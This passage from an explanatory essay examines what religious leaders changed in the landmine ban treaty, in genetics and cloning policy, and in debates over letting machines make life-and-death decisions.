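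Cambodian Buddhist monks also joined the campaign. Ceyrac worked closely with an abbot named Monichenda, whose monks set up aid projects and went on long marches with him. Ceyrac thought this unusual, because monks in that tradition do not generally take part in public life. Another monk, Maha Ghosananda, led yearly peace walks through parts of the country that were still mined. In April 1996 monks marched in Phnom Penh, shortly before the UN conference ended without a ban.

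The monks had an authority with Cambodians that a Catholic order lacked in a Buddhist country. Their influence on Cambodia's decision to sign the treaty is harder to show, because the government had its own strong reasons to support a ban. Cambodia had one of the worst mine problems in the world and needed foreign money to clear the mines.

### Lobbying in the United States

Relief agencies took the campaign to congregations in rich countries. Religion News Service (1997) reported in August that Lutheran World Relief and its allies had gathered some 82,000 signatures asking the United States to support a ban. Other Protestant, Catholic and Jewish groups had collected tens of thousands more. Agencies such as Catholic Relief Services, Church World Service and World Vision could tell churchgoers how mines affected projects their donations funded. That July a mine in Cambodia killed two children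 whom World Vision sponsored.

American Catholics launched their own campaign on 12 June 1997, with 17 national organisations taking part. They planned posters, videos and speaking tours for dioceses and parishes. They also backed a bill by Senator Patrick Leahy to end most American use of antipersonnel mines. By then Austria had finished its third draft of the treaty and dozens of governments supported it, so the Catholic campaign could do little for the treaty. It was aimed instead at the Clinton administration, which opposed the Ottawa process.

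On 31 July McCarrick and other senior Catholics delivered a letter to Sandy Berger, President Bill Clinton's national security adviser, asking the United States to become fully engaged in the Ottawa process. On 18 August the White House announced that it would join the talks.

Religion News Service reported that the lobbying appeared to have worked, and the timing is consistent with that, but others were pressing Clinton as well. More than half the Senate had co-sponsored Leahy's bill. In 1996 retired generals, including Norman Schwarzkopf, the American commander in the 1991 Gulf War, had told Clinton in an open letter that a ban would be militarily responsible. Religion News Service also noted that the administration increasingly appeared to be trying to wreck the treaty. The churches probably made the reversal more likely, but no published account by an official shows that they caused it.

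The reversal lasted a month. In Oslo the Americans wanted to continue using mines in South Korea, where 37,000 US troops faced the North, and to keep the antipersonnel mines they scattered with anti-tank mines. Other governments refused, and on 17 September Clinton announced that the United States would not sign the treaty.

This outcome shows a risk in what the churches had asked for. Handicap International, which fits mine victims with artificial limbs, suspected in August that Clinton was joining the talks to weaken the ban, and said it preferred a strong treaty without the United States to a weak one with it. McCarrick's colleagues also wanted a ban without exceptions. Under the consensus rule of the UN conference, American participation could have prevented one, but the talks Clinton joined allowed voting, which removed that danger.

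### Would governments have banned mines anyway?

Six secular organisations founded the ICBL: Handicap International, Human Rights Watch, Medico International, the Mines Advisory Group, Physicians for Human Rights and the Vietnam veterans' foundation. The Humanitarian Practice Network's *The Ottawa Convention and the Nobel Prize* (1998) lists no church or church agency among the steering committee's members, though religious bodies belonged to some of the national campaigns on the committee. The Red Cross supplied the medical evidence, Canada took the diplomatic risk, and Austria wrote the treaty text.

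Diana, Princess of Wales, brought the campaign more publicity than any church could. In January 1997 she walked through a partly cleared minefield in Angola in front of television cameras, and in August she visited survivors in Bosnia. She died on 31 August, the day before the Oslo conference opened, so newspapers around the world were printing photographs of her with amputees while delegates negotiated. Her effect on the treaty is easy to exaggerate, because nearly 100 governments had already endorsed a total ban in June.

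Williams attributes the campaign's success to the charities' experience in mined countries, Canada's willingness to leave the normal diplomatic process and the use of voting. Her essay does not credit churches separately, and the Cambodian monks appear only in a photograph of them marching. Williams and Valcárcel Silvela were each writing about their own organisation, but Williams's explanation fits the order of events better.

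The Holy See signed the treaty and ratified it in February 1998. In the 2004 *Message of John Paul II to the First Conference*, the pope said the Holy See had been one of the first to ratify, and he credited the ICBL and other non-governmental organisations with a crucial role in the treaty's adoption. The Holy See had no mines to destroy. The treaty needed 40 ratifications to enter into force and had them by September 1998, so the Holy See's ratification sped this up by a few weeks at most.

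Without the churches, governments would probably have signed much the same treaty in 1997. The campaign would have reached fewer people in American congregations and in Cambodia, and fewer survivors might have spoken at its meetings. If the Jesuits influenced the treaty's text, it was most likely in the provision for members to help mine victims, which was also one of the campaign's three aims. But Handicap International wanted the same thing and had worked with amputees for just as long.

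Religious bodies may have contributed more after 1997, when public attention moved elsewhere. The treaty has no inspectors, so it depends on people willing to keep monitoring it. The Jesuit Refugee Service still helps to do this in Cambodia and runs programmes for disabled villagers. In 2004 the Holy See started a campaign to inform local churches about mines.

### American policy since Clinton

For about 25 years, the United States mostly behaved as if it had joined the Mine Ban Treaty. It produced no new antipersonnel mines, used them only once, in Afghanistan in 2002, and gave more money than any other country for clearing mines, according to *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026). This is some of the best evidence that a treaty can restrain a government that refuses to sign it. But in those years the United States rarely needed to stop a large army from advancing, which is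 the main purpose of mines.

Official US policy changed with each president. In 2020 Donald Trump's administration let commanders use mines again anywhere in the world. Joe Biden banned their use outside Korea in 2022, but sent antipersonnel mines to Ukraine in late 2024. On 2 December 2025 Pete Hegseth, Trump's secretary of war, lifted Biden's restrictions in a memo published by the Department of War (2025).

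Hegseth's memo allows senior commanders to use antipersonnel mines without geographic limits in major conflicts and other exceptional circumstances. The mines must destroy themselves within 30 days and have a back-up that deactivates them if that fails. The policy stays in force until Hegseth signs a permanent one, which he asked his staff to recommend within 90 days. He argued that mines let a smaller force hold its ground by slowing an enemy and steering it toward American fire.

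The safeguards address McCarrick's point about peacetime and make these mines much less dangerous than those in Cambodia, but their value depends on the mechanism working. Experts quoted in the Daily Herald's *Hegseth reverses land mine policy to allow use of controversial weapon* warned that such mines often fail to deactivate.

In April 2026 Human Rights Watch asked Secretary Hegseth about reports that American aircraft had dropped anti-vehicle mines in or near populated areas of Iran in March (*Letter to Secretary Hegseth on US Landmines in Iran*, 2026). The 1997 treaty would not have forbidden those mines even if the United States had joined it.

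Quakers still lobby against the policy through the Friends Committee on National Legislation (FCNL). A brief by FCNL (2021) relies partly on military testimony, citing doubts about the value of mines from General Alfred Gray, a former head of the Marine Corps, and from a 2002 report by Congress's auditors. The Quakers lose little by arguing in secular terms, because whether a mine is worth its harm is partly a military question.

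### Why five European countries left

Until 2025 no country had ever left the treaty. Five have now done so, all of them with borders on or near Russia.

| Country | Joined | Withdrawal took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | 2003 | 27 December 2025 |
| Estonia | 2004 | 27 December 2025 |
| Latvia | 2005 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 2012 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 2012 | 20 February 2026 |

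In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states recommended leaving the Ottawa Convention to give their forces "flexibility and freedom of choice", according to JURIST's *Poland, Baltic states recommend withdrawing from Ottawa Convention over security concerns* (2025). South Asia Times' *Poland and Baltic States to Dump Landmines Treaty Citing Russian Threat* reports that Finland's defence minister, Antti Häkkänen, told Reuters that Russia's mass use of infantry in Ukraine was a reason to reconsider antipersonnel mines.

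All five countries could already use anti-tank mines legally, so the military case for antipersonnel mines depends on what they add. They slow soldiers on foot and stop enemy engineers from simply walking up to anti-tank mines and removing them. In an appeal on ReliefWeb, opponents of withdrawal called it a catastrophic step backwards for the protection of civilians and recalled that Finland and Poland knew the long-term danger of these mines at first hand. Both arguments have merit. A marked minefield on a guarded border is much less dangerous to civilians than the mines that guerrillas scattered in Cambodia, but if Russia invaded, the fighting would not stay on the border.

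These countries also joined late. Estonia and Latvia had not signed in 1997, and Lithuania signed in 1999 but took four years to ratify (Delval and Rogers 2025, *Legality and Reality*). Norway also borders Russia but has stayed in the treaty. It belonged to Canada's original group of supporters and hosted the Oslo conference. This suggests that governments that helped make the ban are more attached to it, though Norway's border with Russia is much shorter than Finland's.

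Appeals from moral leaders and landmine survivors did not stop five European states from withdrawing from the Mine Ban Treaty. Poland's parliament voted to leave even though the country is mostly Catholic and John Paul II, the only Polish pope, had repeatedly urged every country to join. On 17 June 2025 Channareth, a landmine survivor, handed the treaty's president an appeal from 101 Nobel laureates (Human Rights Watch, *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty*, 2025). The Baltic states gave formal notice of withdrawal ten days later.

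Ukraine, which is also a member, announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty. The treaty does not allow suspension, and a member cannot complete its withdrawal while at war. The other members rejected Ukraine's decision that December but cannot enforce the rules.

### Casualties and stockpiles

Mines and unexploded munitions killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). About 84 percent were civilians. The ICBL counted 6,279 such casualties for 2024 in its yearly report, Landmine Monitor. Many incidents in war zones go unrecorded.

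Syria accounted for about 90 percent of the worldwide increase in casualties. Its count rose from 1,015 to 1,602 as people returned home after the fall of the Assad government. Myanmar, where the army and its opponents both lay mines, had the highest total for the third year running, with 1,891. Neither country belongs to the treaty, and together they had just over half of the world's recorded casualties. The five withdrawals from the treaty did not cause the increase, since the first took effect only four days before the end of 2025.

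Religion News Service reported in 1997 that a mine killed or maimed someone every 22 minutes, which works out to about 24,000 people a year. Campaigners used this rough estimate, while today's figures count only recorded cases, so comparing the two overstates the improvement. But a large fall is plausible, because members of the treaty stopped laying mines and cleared a great deal of land.

The effect on stockpiles is clearer. Landmine Monitor (2025) reports that 94 member countries have finished destroying their stocks, more than 55 million mines in total. Those mines can't be used even if a country later changes its mind. Greece and Ukraine still hold stocks, though their deadlines passed in 2008 and 2010.

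The treaty still has 162 members, because Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga joined while the five were leaving. None of the three borders Russia or was planning to make mines, so they do not replace the old members militarily. Lithuania intends to make antipersonnel mines with Finland, according to Brussels Signal (2025), and Poland wants to become self-sufficient in them. In November 2026 Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026) reported that Poland and Finland planned to make millions of mines. Clearance teams around the world destroyed about 115,000 antipersonnel mines in 2025, according to MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026).

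## What did religious leaders change in genetics and cloning?

Campaigners against landmines agreed on what they wanted, and most governments came to agree with them. Religious leaders who wanted limits on genetics had neither advantage, because the research might lead to cures for children and the faiths disagreed about which parts of it were wrong. They disagreed most sharply over whether a human embryo has the rights of a person.

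### The 1980 letter

In 1972 Ananda Chakrabarty, a researcher at General Electric, applied for a patent on a bacterium he had altered to digest oil spills. The US Supreme Court ruled for him in June 1980 by five votes to four. Chief Justice Warren Burger held that whether the invention was alive made no legal difference, as Whitesides recounts.

Claire Randall, Rabbi Bernard Mandelbaum and Bishop Thomas Kelly signed the letter that followed from the Protestant, Jewish and Catholic associations. They accepted that new organisms might cure diseases or clean up oil. But they warned that an organism that escapes goes on reproducing, whereas a government can ban a harmful chemical such as the pesticide DDT. They thought it naive to expect companies to set profit aside. They also recalled that some people had always wanted to "correct" others to fit their own idea of humanity, and wrote that "those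 who would play God will be tempted as never before."

Religious leaders wanted the president to let a broad range of people advise the government, Congress to revise the patent laws, and the United States to work on international guidelines through bodies such as the UN. President Carter's science adviser took the first request to the President's Commission, but Congress did not revise the patent laws.

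### What "playing God" could mean

The President's Commission for the Study of Ethical Problems in Medicine began by asking the three associations to explain what was wrong with splicing human genes according to their own traditions. The scholars they appointed did not say that it was wrong in itself. They answered that God had made human beings "co-creators" with a duty to use their powers well, and that refusing a technique that might cure hereditary disease would raise ethical problems of its own.

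The Commission then had to work out what else people might mean by the phrase. It thought some were expressing awe that scientists were close to understanding how life works, and awe is a reason to be careful but not an objection.

Others meant that scientists were interfering with nature. If interference means any change that would not have happened without human beings, the objection also applies to spectacles and heart surgery. If it means breaking the laws of nature, nobody can do it, and gene splicing works only by following those laws. A critic could still say that gene splicing violates God's purposes for nature, but would have to show which purposes and how anyone knows them, which none of the associations' scholars had tried to do.

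A third group objected to mixing species. The Commission pointed out that farmers had long bred mules from horses and donkeys, and tangelos from tangerines and grapefruit. DNA also passes between species without human help. The Commission concluded that crossing species lines could not be wrong in itself.

The Commission found its "rational kernel" in the idea that people who use godlike powers lack godlike knowledge, so they cannot foresee everything that a new organism or an altered gene will do. But this worry about consequences calls for caution and testing, and it weakens as knowledge improves.

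The Commission concluded that no current or planned use of genetic engineering was "intrinsically wrong or irreligious per se". It still called for especially close scrutiny of changes that children would inherit. It thought that attempts to enhance healthy people could drift toward trying to perfect them, because nobody can draw a firm line between treatment and enhancement. It also took seriously the prospect of creatures that were part human and part animal, which people might treat as slaves.

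Of the signers' concerns, the Commission took up most fully the question of who would control the technology. It observed that an expert may be able to say an outcome has a 5 percent chance, but that this does not settle whether the risk is acceptable or who should bear it. It recommended an oversight body that scientists would not dominate and that would be independent of the agencies funding the research, much like what the three associations had asked for.

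The Commission mostly sorted objections into two kinds, that an act is wrong in itself or that its results are bad. This was the weak point in its reasoning, because the Christian writer C. S. Lewis, whom it quoted, had made an argument that fits neither. He thought that a generation able to choose its descendants' nature would have a power over them that they could never have over it. Such power could be wrong even if every child turned out healthy, just as owning a slave is wrong even if the owner is kind. Parents already shape their children without their consent, so the argument needs a reason why genes are different. One possible reason is that a grown child can reject her upbringing but not her genes.

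Some critics thought the debate had skipped the question of whether to proceed at all. In January 1983, The Christian Science Monitor's opinion piece *Gene splicing* complained that witnesses at congressional hearings on the report had discussed only how to proceed. Whitesides makes a related complaint about the Commission's argument that researchers and investors would go elsewhere if the United States stopped. That argument is a fair warning about a ban in one country, but it is also a reason for the international rules that the letter's signers had wanted.

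The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, already had a committee that reviewed the safety of gene-splicing experiments. After the Commission reported, the committee also began to consider the treatment of human patients. In its 1985 guidelines, it declined to consider any proposal to alter the germline, the cells that pass genes to children. A study prompted by religious leaders had thus helped to produce an official limit. The scientists on the committee had their own reason for the limit, since nobody could yet make such changes safely.

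### The appeals of 1983 and 1995

In June 1983 a group of religious leaders asked Congress to ban genetic engineering of the human germline. Christianity Today's *Diverse Christian Leaders Unite against Genetic Engineering* puts the number of signers at about 60, and the Washington Post at about 75. They ranged from Jerry Falwell, who led the conservative Moral Majority, to Jim Wallis of the left-leaning evangelical magazine Sojourners. The president of the National Council of Churches and more than 20 Catholic bishops also signed.

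Jeremy Rifkin, a secular activist who campaigned against biotechnology, wrote the resolution. He argued that if doctors were allowed to remove the genes for diabetes and sickle cell anaemia, there would be no logical place to stop, and they could go on to remove those for short sight or left-handedness. He also feared that people would reduce human genetic diversity and make the species more vulnerable.

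Hilts (1983) interviewed the signers for *Clergymen Ask Ban on Efforts To Alter Genes* and found that they disagreed about what they had signed. James Draper, the president of the Southern Baptist Convention, opposed all gene engineering and wanted doctors to rely on conventional medicine. A spokesman for Falwell's organisation had no objection to altering genes to cure Tay-Sachs disease, which kills small children. Rabbi Wolfe Kelman, who headed the association of Conservative rabbis, thought a known cure would outweigh other considerations. The head of the Episcopal Church saw the resolution as a way to start a debate.

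Alexander Capron, who had directed the Commission's staff, compared the resolution to "crying fire in a crowded theater". The biologist David Baltimore accused the signers of ignoring the suffering of future children. He agreed, on technical grounds, with much of what they wanted, but objected to making the ban absolute.

The coalition soon broke up, and Congress did not pass the ban. According to Whitesides, many signers later admitted that they had never seen Rifkin's letter, and members of the United Church of Christ backed away from a total ban. Pope John Paul II also helped quiet Catholic protest. In October 1982 he had told scientists that he supported gene splicing to relieve chromosomal diseases but condemned experiments on embryos.

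Rifkin tried again on 18 May 1995, this time against patents on human genes and genetically engineered animals. In 1988 Harvard University had patented a mouse bred to develop cancer, and the patent office had recently approved patents on more animals. Leaders from about 80 faiths and denominations, including Jews, Muslims, Hindus and Buddhists, backed the appeal. They argued that nobody should patent humans or animals because they are God's creations. Richard Land of the Southern Baptist Convention called the marketing of human life "a form of genetic slavery".

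The Lutheran theologian Ted Peters replied in *Patenting Life*, published in First Things. He objected that the appeal set God's creation against human creativity, when Christians and Jews believe that God gave people creativity to improve the world. He also thought that Rifkin, who wanted to "resacralize" nature, had led the signers away from their own religions. Peters wrote that nature is not sacred in Christianity or Judaism because only God is. He wanted religious leaders to worry instead about insurers and employers who might reject people with bad genes.

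Peters had the better theological argument. If something could not be patented because God created it, it would be hard to explain why a farmer may own a field of wheat. He was less accurate about the law. He assured readers that the patent office did not patent things that already existed in nature, but it was then granting patents on human genes that scientists had merely isolated from the body. The Supreme Court ended that practice in 2013, after medical associations, researchers and patients sued. It relied on the old rule that a product of nature is not an invention, not on the claim that God had made the genes.

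Peters also had a stake in the success of genetic research. He directed a theological study at the Center for Theology and the Natural Sciences in Berkeley, funded with $1.4 million from the government's project to map human genes. Whitesides describes it as the first theological inquiry to receive federal money. Rabbi Moshe Tendler of Yeshiva University, an Orthodox authority on medical ethics, had accused the centre of "packing the jury" with liberals. But Peters's worry about insurers proved sound. In 2008 Congress banned genetic discrimination in health insurance and employment.

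### What the faiths say about embryos

In *Donum Vitae* (1987), the Vatican taught that everyone must treat an embryo as a person from conception. Its argument rests more on biology and moral reasoning than on the Bible, which does not mention fertilisation. The Vatican reasoned that a new organism with its own genes begins to develop when sperm and egg fuse, and that no later moment clearly turns it into a person. The church has never defined when God gives an embryo a soul, but John Paul II argued that the mere probability of killing a person was enough to forbid destroying an embryo, much as a hunter may not shoot at a shape in the bushes that might be a man.

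The usual objection to this view is that an embryo can split into twins during its first two weeks, which has led some philosophers, including a few Catholics, to doubt that it is an individual before then. The standard reply is that a flatworm cut in half can become two, but it was still one flatworm before the cut.

Catholic teaching also holds that a child should come from the sexual union of a married couple. The church therefore rejects in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which a laboratory joins egg and sperm, even when no embryo dies. The two principles conflict over embryos left frozen in clinics. A woman who carried one to birth would save its life, but only by taking part in a form of reproduction that the church considers wrong. In 2008 the Vatican affirmed the frozen embryos' dignity but expressed reservations about adopting them. Catholic ethicists still disagree about the practice,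 according to EWTN News' *Catholic ethicists debate morality of embryo adoption* (2026).

Jewish law starts from different texts. In Exodus, a man who causes a miscarriage during a fight pays a fine, whereas a killer faces death, so the rabbis concluded that a fetus does not have the legal status of a person who has been born. A passage in the Talmud describes an embryo in its first 40 days as "mere water". Many rabbis infer that an embryo in a laboratory dish, which cannot develop unless someone places it in a womb, has a lower status still. The duty to save life, by contrast, overrides most other commandments. In 2001 two leading American Orthodox organisations supported research on stem cells from embryos that IVF patients no longer needed. Stem cells can turn into many kinds of tissue, and scientists hoped to use them to replace damaged tissue. Some rabbis, such as J. David Bleich, also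 apply the ban on destroying a fetus to embryos outside the body.

Muslim jurists start from a Qur'anic passage (23:12–14) that describes a human being developing in stages, from a drop of fluid to a lump of flesh and then "another creation". In a saying of the Prophet, an angel breathes the spirit into the fetus after three periods of 40 days. Most jurists therefore place ensoulment at 120 days, and some at about 40. Both dates are long after the few days an embryo spends in a laboratory. In 2003 the Islamic Fiqh Council in Mecca, a body of Sunni jurists, permitted research on spare IVF embryos if the parents agreed, but forbade creating embryos for research. Ali Khamenei, who also ruled against nuclear weapons, approved embryo research in 2002, and Iranian scientists soon produced their own stem cells.

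Protestants have no agreed position. Southern Baptists have come close to the Catholic view, while the largest American Presbyterian church supported research on spare embryos in 2001. In *A Matter of Life and Death*, an evangelical argument for Christian political action on biotechnology, Gushee (2001) opposed using embryos but welcomed stem cells from adults and umbilical cords. He saw inherited disease as a result of humanity's fall into sin, and so as something Christians should try to cure. In 2000 the Russian Orthodox bishops rejected IVF that discards spare embryos and condemned cloning people, but saw nothing wrong with cloning isolated cells and tissues.

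In early Buddhist texts, a human life begins when consciousness arrives in the womb. This suggests a strict view of abortion but is harder to apply to embryos in a laboratory dish. In 2004 the South Korean scientist Hwang Woo-suk, a Buddhist who was later found to have faked his cloning results, said that cloning fitted his religion because it recycled life.

### Dolly and the American commission

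In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult sheep's cell. They replaced the nucleus of an egg with the nucleus of a body cell and started the egg dividing. Nobody knew whether this would work in people. Within days President Bill Clinton asked the National Bioethics Advisory Commission to report, and on 4 March he suspended federal funding for human cloning, giving moral and spiritual reasons.

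The commission heard from religious witnesses on 13 and 14 March. Father Albert Moraczewski, a Catholic, argued that cloning people went beyond the authority God had given humans. The earlier Commission had not heard this kind of trespass argument from its scholars. The Protestant theologian Nancy Duff proposed ethical guidelines for research in her testimony, printed as Duff (1997), *Reflections on Human Cloning*. Tendler and another rabbi, Elliot Dorff, asked the commission not to recommend a ban on research, according to The NIH Catalyst (1997). Tendler recalled that governments had often blocked useful medicine and encouraged doctors to take part in atrocities.

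Some of the disagreements crossed religious lines. Peters argued that a clone would be as much an individual as a twin is, and called the fear that it would not be a "religious yuck factor". Religion News Service (1997) reported that Tendler, who opposed a ban on research, disagreed with Peters about a clone's individuality.

The National Bioethics Advisory Commission devoted a chapter of *Cloning Human Beings* (1997) to religious views, then turned in the next chapter to ethical principles "not tied to any particular religious tradition". It recommended a law against using cloning to create a child, basing this on what Baptist Press, quoting the Washington Post, called "the common ground of safety concerns". It did not propose to stop private laboratories from cloning embryos for research.

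The witnesses who thought cloning wrong in itself had gained a prohibition, but it rested on safety and so should end once the procedure became safe. Clinton's draft bill followed that logic. It required the commission to report within four and a half years on whether to continue the prohibition, according to a Domestic Policy Council memorandum.

Nearly everyone in Congress opposed cloning babies. The Catholic bishops and many evangelicals also wanted to ban cloning embryos for research, since scientists would have to destroy them. Gushee called this kind of cloning "odious" because it makes a human life in order to end it. The House of Representatives passed a complete ban in 2001 and again in 2003. In the Senate, neither that ban nor a narrower one on cloning babies could get enough votes, so the United States still has no federal law that makes cloning a person a crime. Religious opponents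 might have won the narrower ban if they had accepted it, though scientists who wanted to clone embryos also refused to compromise.

Religious leaders' opposition did more to restrict public money. Since 1996 Congress has renewed a yearly ban on federal funding for research that creates or destroys embryos. In August 2001 President George W. Bush allowed funding for research on stem cells that scientists had already taken from embryos, but not on new ones. Whitesides notes that this was more federal support than before. In 2009 President Barack Obama lifted the restriction on newer stem cells, but the congressional ban remained.

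### The laws in Germany and Italy

Germany's Embryo Protection Act, in force since 1991, makes it a crime to create an embryo for any purpose except pregnancy, to use one for research that does not benefit it, to clone a person, or to use a reproductive cell with artificially altered genes. In 1989 the country's Protestant and Catholic churches issued a joint declaration defending life from its beginning. But many non-religious Germans also remembered Nazi doctors' experiments and their plans to breed a better race. The constitution already declared human dignity inviolable, and feminists and Greens distrusted reproductive medicine for their own reasons. Much of the country therefore already favoured the kind of limits the churches wanted.

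In its official explanation of the bill, the government justified the germline ban on strict safety grounds, not on the sanctity of the embryo. It reasoned that scientists could develop the technique only by experimenting on human beings, which was irresponsible while mistakes were irreversible.

The German churches later disagreed publicly about stem cell research. A 2002 law let researchers import embryonic stem cells produced abroad before that year. In 2008 parliament moved the date forward so that researchers could use newer cells. Wolfgang Huber, the leading Protestant bishop, accepted moving the date once, while the Catholic bishops opposed any change. Annette Schavan, the research minister and a prominent Catholic, supported the change.

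Italy offers better evidence of religious influence. A 2004 law banned embryo research, sperm and egg donation, and the freezing of embryos in most cases. Doctors could create no more than three embryos at a time and had to transfer them all together. Opponents forced a referendum on parts of the law in June 2005. An Italian referendum to repeal a law counts only if more than half the electorate votes, so Cardinal Camillo Ruini, the head of the bishops' conference, urged Catholics not to vote. About 26 percent of the electorate voted. Nearly 90 percent of them voted to lift the limits on research, but the result was void.

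Ruini was only part of the reason three quarters of Italians stayed home. Every Italian referendum to repeal a law since 1997 had failed for lack of voters, and many people found the questions hard to follow. The bishops' tactic was shrewd because people who stayed home out of indifference helped their side. The low turnout is therefore weak evidence of how many Italians agreed with them. Judges have since removed much of the law, including the three-embryo limit in 2009 and the ban on donors in 2014, but the ban on embryo research remains.

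### The United Nations vote on cloning

In 2001 France and Germany proposed a treaty against cloning babies. No government spoke in favour of the practice, and a narrow treaty might have passed quickly. But the United States, Costa Rica and the Holy See, among others, also wanted to ban cloning embryos for research. Britain, Belgium and China, which allowed such research or wanted to, would not agree.

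Muslim jurists had condemned the cloning of people, mainly because it would confuse family descent, but had not agreed on whether an embryo a few days old had full protection. In November 2003 Iran, speaking for the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, moved to postpone the question, and the motion passed by 80 votes to 79.

The General Assembly gave up on the binding treaty that campaigners for a total ban had wanted, and on 8 March 2005 it adopted a non-binding declaration instead. The declaration calls on governments to prohibit human cloning "inasmuch as" it is "incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life". A government that saw no such conflict in research cloning could therefore claim to comply. The vote was 84 to 34, with 37 abstentions, many of them from Muslim countries. Britain announced that its research would continue.

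### Heritable gene editing

In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had genetically edited to make them resistant to HIV. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China later made it a crime to implant an edited embryo.

For roughly a decade, the United States Congress has used annual federal spending bills to prevent the Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Because the agency must approve trials of new treatments, this makes such trials illegal in practice, according to Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026). Private laboratories may still edit embryos that they do not implant. ISCT's *The likely future of heritable human genome editing* (2025) explains that Britain also allows licensed research but forbids anyone to transfer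 an edited embryo to a womb. A 1997 European treaty also bans heritable changes, though Britain and Germany have not joined it.

The law is looser elsewhere. Preventive, an American start-up, has considered working in the United Arab Emirates. A reporter told KQED that embryo editing is legal there. Two other companies have closed because of money problems and internal conflict, according to the Center for Genetics and Society, which tracks the industry and is critical of it.

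The scientific objection is that editing often changes only some of an embryo's cells. Doctors can safely remove only a few cells to test, so the test may miss errors in the rest, and any child would pass those errors on. Few couples need the technique, because most who risk passing on a disease can use IVF and choose an unaffected embryo. Undark cites an estimate that fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States involve parents who would pass a disease on to every embryo.

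In May 2025 three scientific and industry bodies called for a ten-year worldwide moratorium on heritable human genome editing, and they repeated the call that November in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025). Smith and Hunt (2026), in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, give the reasons as lack of medical need, unproven safety, and unsettled questions of ethics and governance. Some owners of the technology also restrict it. The Broad Institute, a research centre in Massachusetts, licenses a more precise method called base editing but forbids licensees to use it on the human germline.

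Catholics responded quickly when news of base editing in human embryos spread in June 2026. In *‘Base Editing’ Embryos’ Takes a Further Unethical Step*, Meaney (2026) called it a grave ethical violation and asked why people were hailing it as a milestone. Quiñones (2026) reported in *Bioethicist* that Father Tadeusz Pacholczyk, a Catholic bioethicist, argued that the researchers could have used animal embryos. Two weeks later, Pope Leo XIV told the Jérôme Lejeune Foundation, which supports people with Down syndrome, that no doctor should ever decide whether an embryo lives, as Cardiel (2026) reported in the National Catholic Register.

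These objections concern what happens to embryos now, and they do not show that healing an embryo would be wrong. In principle a Catholic should prefer editing to embryo selection, since a doctor who edits is trying to cure an embryo that selection would discard. But scientists have to destroy many embryos to develop the technique, and would probably discard those in which it failed. In 2008 the Vatican judged heritable gene therapy impermissible "in its current state" because of the risk to offspring, and added that it would normally depend on IVF. The risk could disappear, but the objection to IVF would remain unless the church changed its teaching.

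Jewish and Muslim authorities have tended to be more permissive. In 1972 Azriel Rosenfeld, an Orthodox rabbi and computer scientist, argued that Jewish law did not forbid altering genes before conception, partly because it disregards things too small to see. In 2013 the International Islamic Fiqh Academy, a council of jurists from Muslim countries, ruled against current forms of gene therapy on reproductive cells. Jurists worry especially about techniques that would add a third person's genes, since that would confuse a child's descent.

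Safety concerns have probably done more than religion to stop edited embryos from becoming children. The Catholic Church condemns IVF, embryo selection and embryo editing, but American law blocks only the editing, which most scientists also oppose. Religious opposition alone has not stopped IVF, which doctors consider safe and patients want. IVF accounted for about 96,000 American births in 2023, and Arnold (2026) reports in *US Bishops Urge Labor Department to Reject Expanding IVF Insurance Coverage* that the US bishops were still trying in July 2026 to stop the government from expanding insurance coverage for it.

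Religion has still made the American ban harder to remove. The yearly ban is named after Robert Aderholt, a Republican congressman from Alabama who opposes abortion, and politicians who depend on religious voters have reason to keep it. In 2019 a House subcommittee left it out of a spending bill, and the full committee restored it within weeks, though secular scientists and members of both parties also wanted it back. Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and society at Arizona State University, told Undark that the ban had "held a line" and bought time for debate.

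The safety argument against editing is getting weaker. Robin Lovell-Badge, a British biologist who helped organise three international summits on the subject, told Undark that the technology was not ready but was "definitely getting there". If editing becomes reliable, Rabbi Kelman's reasoning from 1983 would favour using it against known diseases, but the Catholic Church would still object to the IVF it requires.

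## Why do religious thinkers say some decisions may not be handed to machines?

The faiths are closer to agreement on whether machines may make decisions than they were on whether embryos are persons. Catholic, Jewish and Muslim authorities mostly accept software that advises a judge, a doctor or a benefits official. Many of them object to delegation, which means letting a machine make the decision or accepting its output without examining it.

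Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* discusses conscience, accountability and irreversible decisions, and includes criteria for tracing who is responsible. *Pope Leo XIV warns against entrusting human-life decisions to machines* (Berdejo, 2026) reports that he returned to the subject in August 2026. Rabbis in American Judaism's Conservative movement had already taken a similar position. In *Halakhic Responses to Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Machines*, Rabbi Daniel Nevins (2019) concluded that only humans have "the right and the responsibility to make life and death decisions", and the movement's law committee approved his responsum by 18 votes to 0.

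Religious writers usually give several reasons at once. Four need separating, because a better machine would remove only some of them.

### Judgment needs a conscience

1. A decision that gravely affects someone's life needs moral judgment as well as calculation.
2. Moral judgment needs a conscience, which is the ability to grasp that an act is good or evil, to choose freely and to accept the consequences.
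3. Machines have no conscience.
4. Therefore a machine may not make such decisions.

The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025) gives the fullest Catholic version of this argument. It holds that, between a machine and a human being, only the human is "truly a moral agent". Pope Francis had argued that a machine makes a technical choice by fixed criteria or statistics, while human beings can also decide "in their hearts". Hospital software, for example, can rank patients waiting for a liver by how many years each would gain. Somebody still has to decide whether years are the right thing to count, and whether a father of small children has a claim that the ranking misses.

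In a Talmudic legend, the sage Rava makes a man and sends him to Rabbi Ze'era, who speaks to him, gets no reply and returns him to dust. Around 1700, Rabbi Tzvi Ashkenazi, whose family believed that an ancestor had made such a creature, or golem, decided that a golem could not count toward the ten people required for public prayer. His son, Jacob Emden, compared a golem to an animal in human form.

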